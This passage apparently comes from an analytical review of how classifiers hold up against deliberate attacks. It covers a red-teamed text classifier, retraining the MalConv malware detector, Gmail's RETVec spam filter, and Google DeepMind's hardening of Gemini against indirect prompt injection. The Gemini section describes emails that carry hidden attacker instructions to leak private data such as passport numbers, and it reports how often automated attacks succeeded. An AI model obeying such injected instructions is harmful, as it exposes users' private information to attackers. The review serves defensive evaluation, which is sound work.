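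The remaining failures were usually less blatant. The worst one sampled from the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final version only implied that someone's father was already dead. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The contractors' times are therefore not a safe estimate of how long a skilled attacker would need.

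How much doubling the time matters also depends on the setting. An attacker who needs one failure can get it in 26 minutes instead of 13, but the extra time might matter more to a spammer who has to find a new wording every day.

### Detecting new malware campaigns

Malware that criminals release over time also tests detectors against attacks written by people. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) asked whether synthetic vectors could help a detector recognize a new campaign from only a few files. The study simulated campaigns with malware from 2019 and 2020. For each of 57 malware families, it trained the detector MalConv on five of the family's files and many files from other families, then tested whether MalConv recognized the family's ten most recent files.

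MalConv converts a file into 128 numbers before classifying it. Phantomware starts from the vector $g$ of a harmless file and moves it towards the new family:

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta_i = w_i\,(\mu_{M,i} - \mu_{G,i})$$

Here $\mu_M$ is the average vector of the family's known files, and $\mu_G$ is the average for the selected harmless files, which lie close to the malware or at the edge of the harmless group. The weight $w_i$ is larger for numbers that separate the two groups well, and $\alpha$ is a random value between 0.1 and 1. Rullo labelled 50 vectors generated this way as malware and retrained MalConv's last layer on them and a selection of real files.

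The number of new files detected rose from 510 to 558 out of 570. False alarms rose too, from under 1% of harmless files to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On a computer with 10,000 harmless programs, that would mean 100 to 800 false alarms.

This makes it hard to credit the gain to the synthetic vectors, because lowering MalConv's threshold would also catch more malware and raise more false alarms, without retraining. In one of Rullo's own checks, moving the vectors towards a randomly chosen different family worked at least as well for 9 of the 23 families in which MalConv had originally missed some malware. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a general shift towards classifying files as malicious. Comparing the two detectors at the same false-alarm rate would settle this.

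Rullo also retrained MalConv on files edited by 11 existing attacks. Detection was about as good as with Phantomware, except on five families where Phantomware did better. False alarms rose by a similar amount. Generating the vectors took about six minutes per family, compared with about 11 hours for all the edited files. Nobody ran the edited files to check that they still worked, so this is not quite a comparison with realistic attacks.

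The kind of edited files used for retraining mattered more than their number. MalConv originally caught one of the ten new files from a family called Vflooder. It caught all ten after retraining on five files from an attack that extends the file header, but only four after retraining on 49 files from an attack that shifts sections of the program. Using 500 Phantomware vectors instead of 50 also made little difference.

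None of this tested an attacker who responds to the retrained detector. The new files came from criminals who had never encountered it. In a further test, the retrained detectors caught 96% of 1,961 files edited to fool the original MalConv, but those attacks were made before the retraining, as were the ones that Si and colleagues' retrained BERT appeared to resist. Rullo also points out that a malware family can change its method completely, for instance from encrypting files directly to encrypting them from inside another process. Training on small edits to old files may not prepare a detector for such a change.

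### Gmail's spam filter

Google (2023) says that senders of spam and scams use lookalike characters, invisible characters and "keyword stuffing" to get past its classifiers. It announced that Gmail's spam filter had started using RETVec, a new way of turning words into vectors, and credited RETVec with a large improvement.

Many text models split a rare or misspelled word into fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so changing one letter can produce quite different fragments. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses no such vocabulary. It encodes up to 16 characters per word, writing each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then reduces the resulting 384 digits to 256 numbers.

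The training data for that network contains words in 157 languages, with 20 copies of each word, 16 of which have random typos. The typos insert, delete, replace or swap characters, and affect up to a quarter of the word. Training pulls the vectors of two copies of a word together and pushes different words apart. The typos are not adversarial examples, because no attack selects them to fool a model. RETVec is therefore a test of whether training on random synthetic changes protects against deliberate ones.

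The laboratory results suggest that the typos contributed little to that protection. Bursztein and colleagues trained several versions of a small BERT classifier on AG News, each with a different way of representing words, then ran three character-level attacks against each version.

| Word representation | Accuracy, unaltered texts (%) | Attacks succeed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SentencePiece (fragments) | 89.8 | 71.3 |
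| fastText (word vectors) | 92.6 | 56.3 |
| RETVec without the typo-trained network | 93.0 | 45.6 |
| RETVec | 93.7 | 44.8 |

RETVec lowered the attack success rate by 26.5 points compared with SentencePiece. Without its typo-trained network, the reduction was only 0.8 points smaller, so nearly all of it came from the binary encoding of characters. Training the network on random typos mainly helped against random typos, where it improved accuracy by up to 15%.

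### What the Gmail figures mean

Google reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's specialized processors by 83%. The 38% figure is easy to misread, since a detection rate can rise by that much only if the filter previously caught at most 72% of spam.

The research paper describes what seems to be the same gain differently. In a test on Google's internal data, RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the old version had missed, with both versions flagging 0.8% of legitimate messages. The share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. If 0.51 points is 38% of what the old filter missed, the old filter missed

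$$\frac{0.51}{0.38} \approx 1.34$$

percent of spam, and the new one about 0.83%. For a service the size of Gmail this is still a valuable improvement.

Bursztein and colleagues changed only the word representation in that test, so the gain came from RETVec as a whole. We can't tell how much came from the encoding and how much from the typo training, because they did not report a spam test without the typo-trained network. The deployed version may also have differed in other ways, since Google says RETVec allowed it to use a smaller model.

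The spam in a stored test set also reflects what worked against earlier filters, and its senders had no chance to respond to RETVec. Spammers could switch to methods that a typo-resistant representation doesn't address, such as keyword stuffing, which adds words without misspelling the existing ones. The published figures don't show how detection changed after spammers encountered the new filter.

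### Prompt injection and Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini, a widely used language model. In the paper's scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarize some emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to send private information elsewhere. The attacker can write anything in the email but doesn't know the private data or control the user's request.

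They built the training data in three steps:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and document search, with invented private information.
2. They ran automated attacks against the model to find instructions that it obeyed, then used these to generate many thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe reply by adding a warning to the prompt and running the model again. They kept replies that did the user's task and ignored the attacker.

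They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training examples were realistic because the attacks, unlike perturbed embeddings, were text that anyone could put in an email. The question is whether the gain carried over to new attacks and tools.

The researchers first reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved tools absent from the hardening data. The researchers then ran three attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic search for instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search searches for strings of random tokens. The table shows how often the attacks extracted a passport number.

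| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 (%) | Gemini 2.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email (used in hardening) | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| | Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar (not used in hardening) | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| | Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller drop than the old attacks had suggested. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap in Meta-SecAlign with their search attack.

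TAP's result with the calendar tool is the most worrying, because it barely improved. Beam Search found nothing that worked with that tool, yet TAP found instructions that worked 94.6% of the time, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. TAP used only 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5 in each scenario, and building a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost under $10.

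These tests used the model alone, while Google's products add other safeguards. The attacks also came from programs rather than people. The results therefore describe a deployed model under laboratory attack and don't measure how often real injected emails succeed against users.

### Separating hardening from everything else

Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in far more than its hardening. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be an attack's success rate on Gemini 2.0, $s_{\text{new}}$ its rate on an unhardened Gemini 2.5, and $s_{\text{hard}}$ its rate on the hardened Gemini 2.5. The measured improvement is

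$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{hard}} = (s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}) + (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{hard}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new generation, and the second is the effect of hardening. Shi and colleagues report only $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{hard}}$. With TAP and the email tool, the improvement was 46 points. If 100% of these attacks would have succeeded against an unhardened Gemini 2.5, hardening accounts for all of the improvement. If 60% would have succeeded, hardening accounts for about 6 points.

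The first bracket can also be negative. The researchers found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability reduced the improvement against TAP and Actor Critic. If so, hardening helps more than the table shows.

A simpler defence in the same study is much easier to assess, because the researchers tested both models with and without it. They placed a warning after the untrusted material, telling the model not to reveal private information. With TAP and the calendar tool, the warning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. In this scenario, the warning did far more than adversarial fine-tuning. A drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information, such as a passport number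 with a travel agent.

Companies could measure hardening in the same way by training a model with and without adversarial examples, keeping everything else the same, and sending each version a random share of real traffic. Detecting small gains takes a lot of labelled data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a filter that misses 1.34% of spam from one that misses 0.83%, a company would need about 6,500 known spam messages per filter. These would need to include spam that got through, which the company would have to find by checking delivered mail or collecting users' reports.

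Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem of adaptation. Spammers who meet both filters will look for messages that pass both, and a trick discovered on the weaker filter may also work on the stronger one. The difference measured during the trial could therefore be smaller or larger than the difference after everyone has the new filter. After the full release, a company would have to keep measuring and also run the old filter on the same mail, without letting it block anything, to see what it would have caught.
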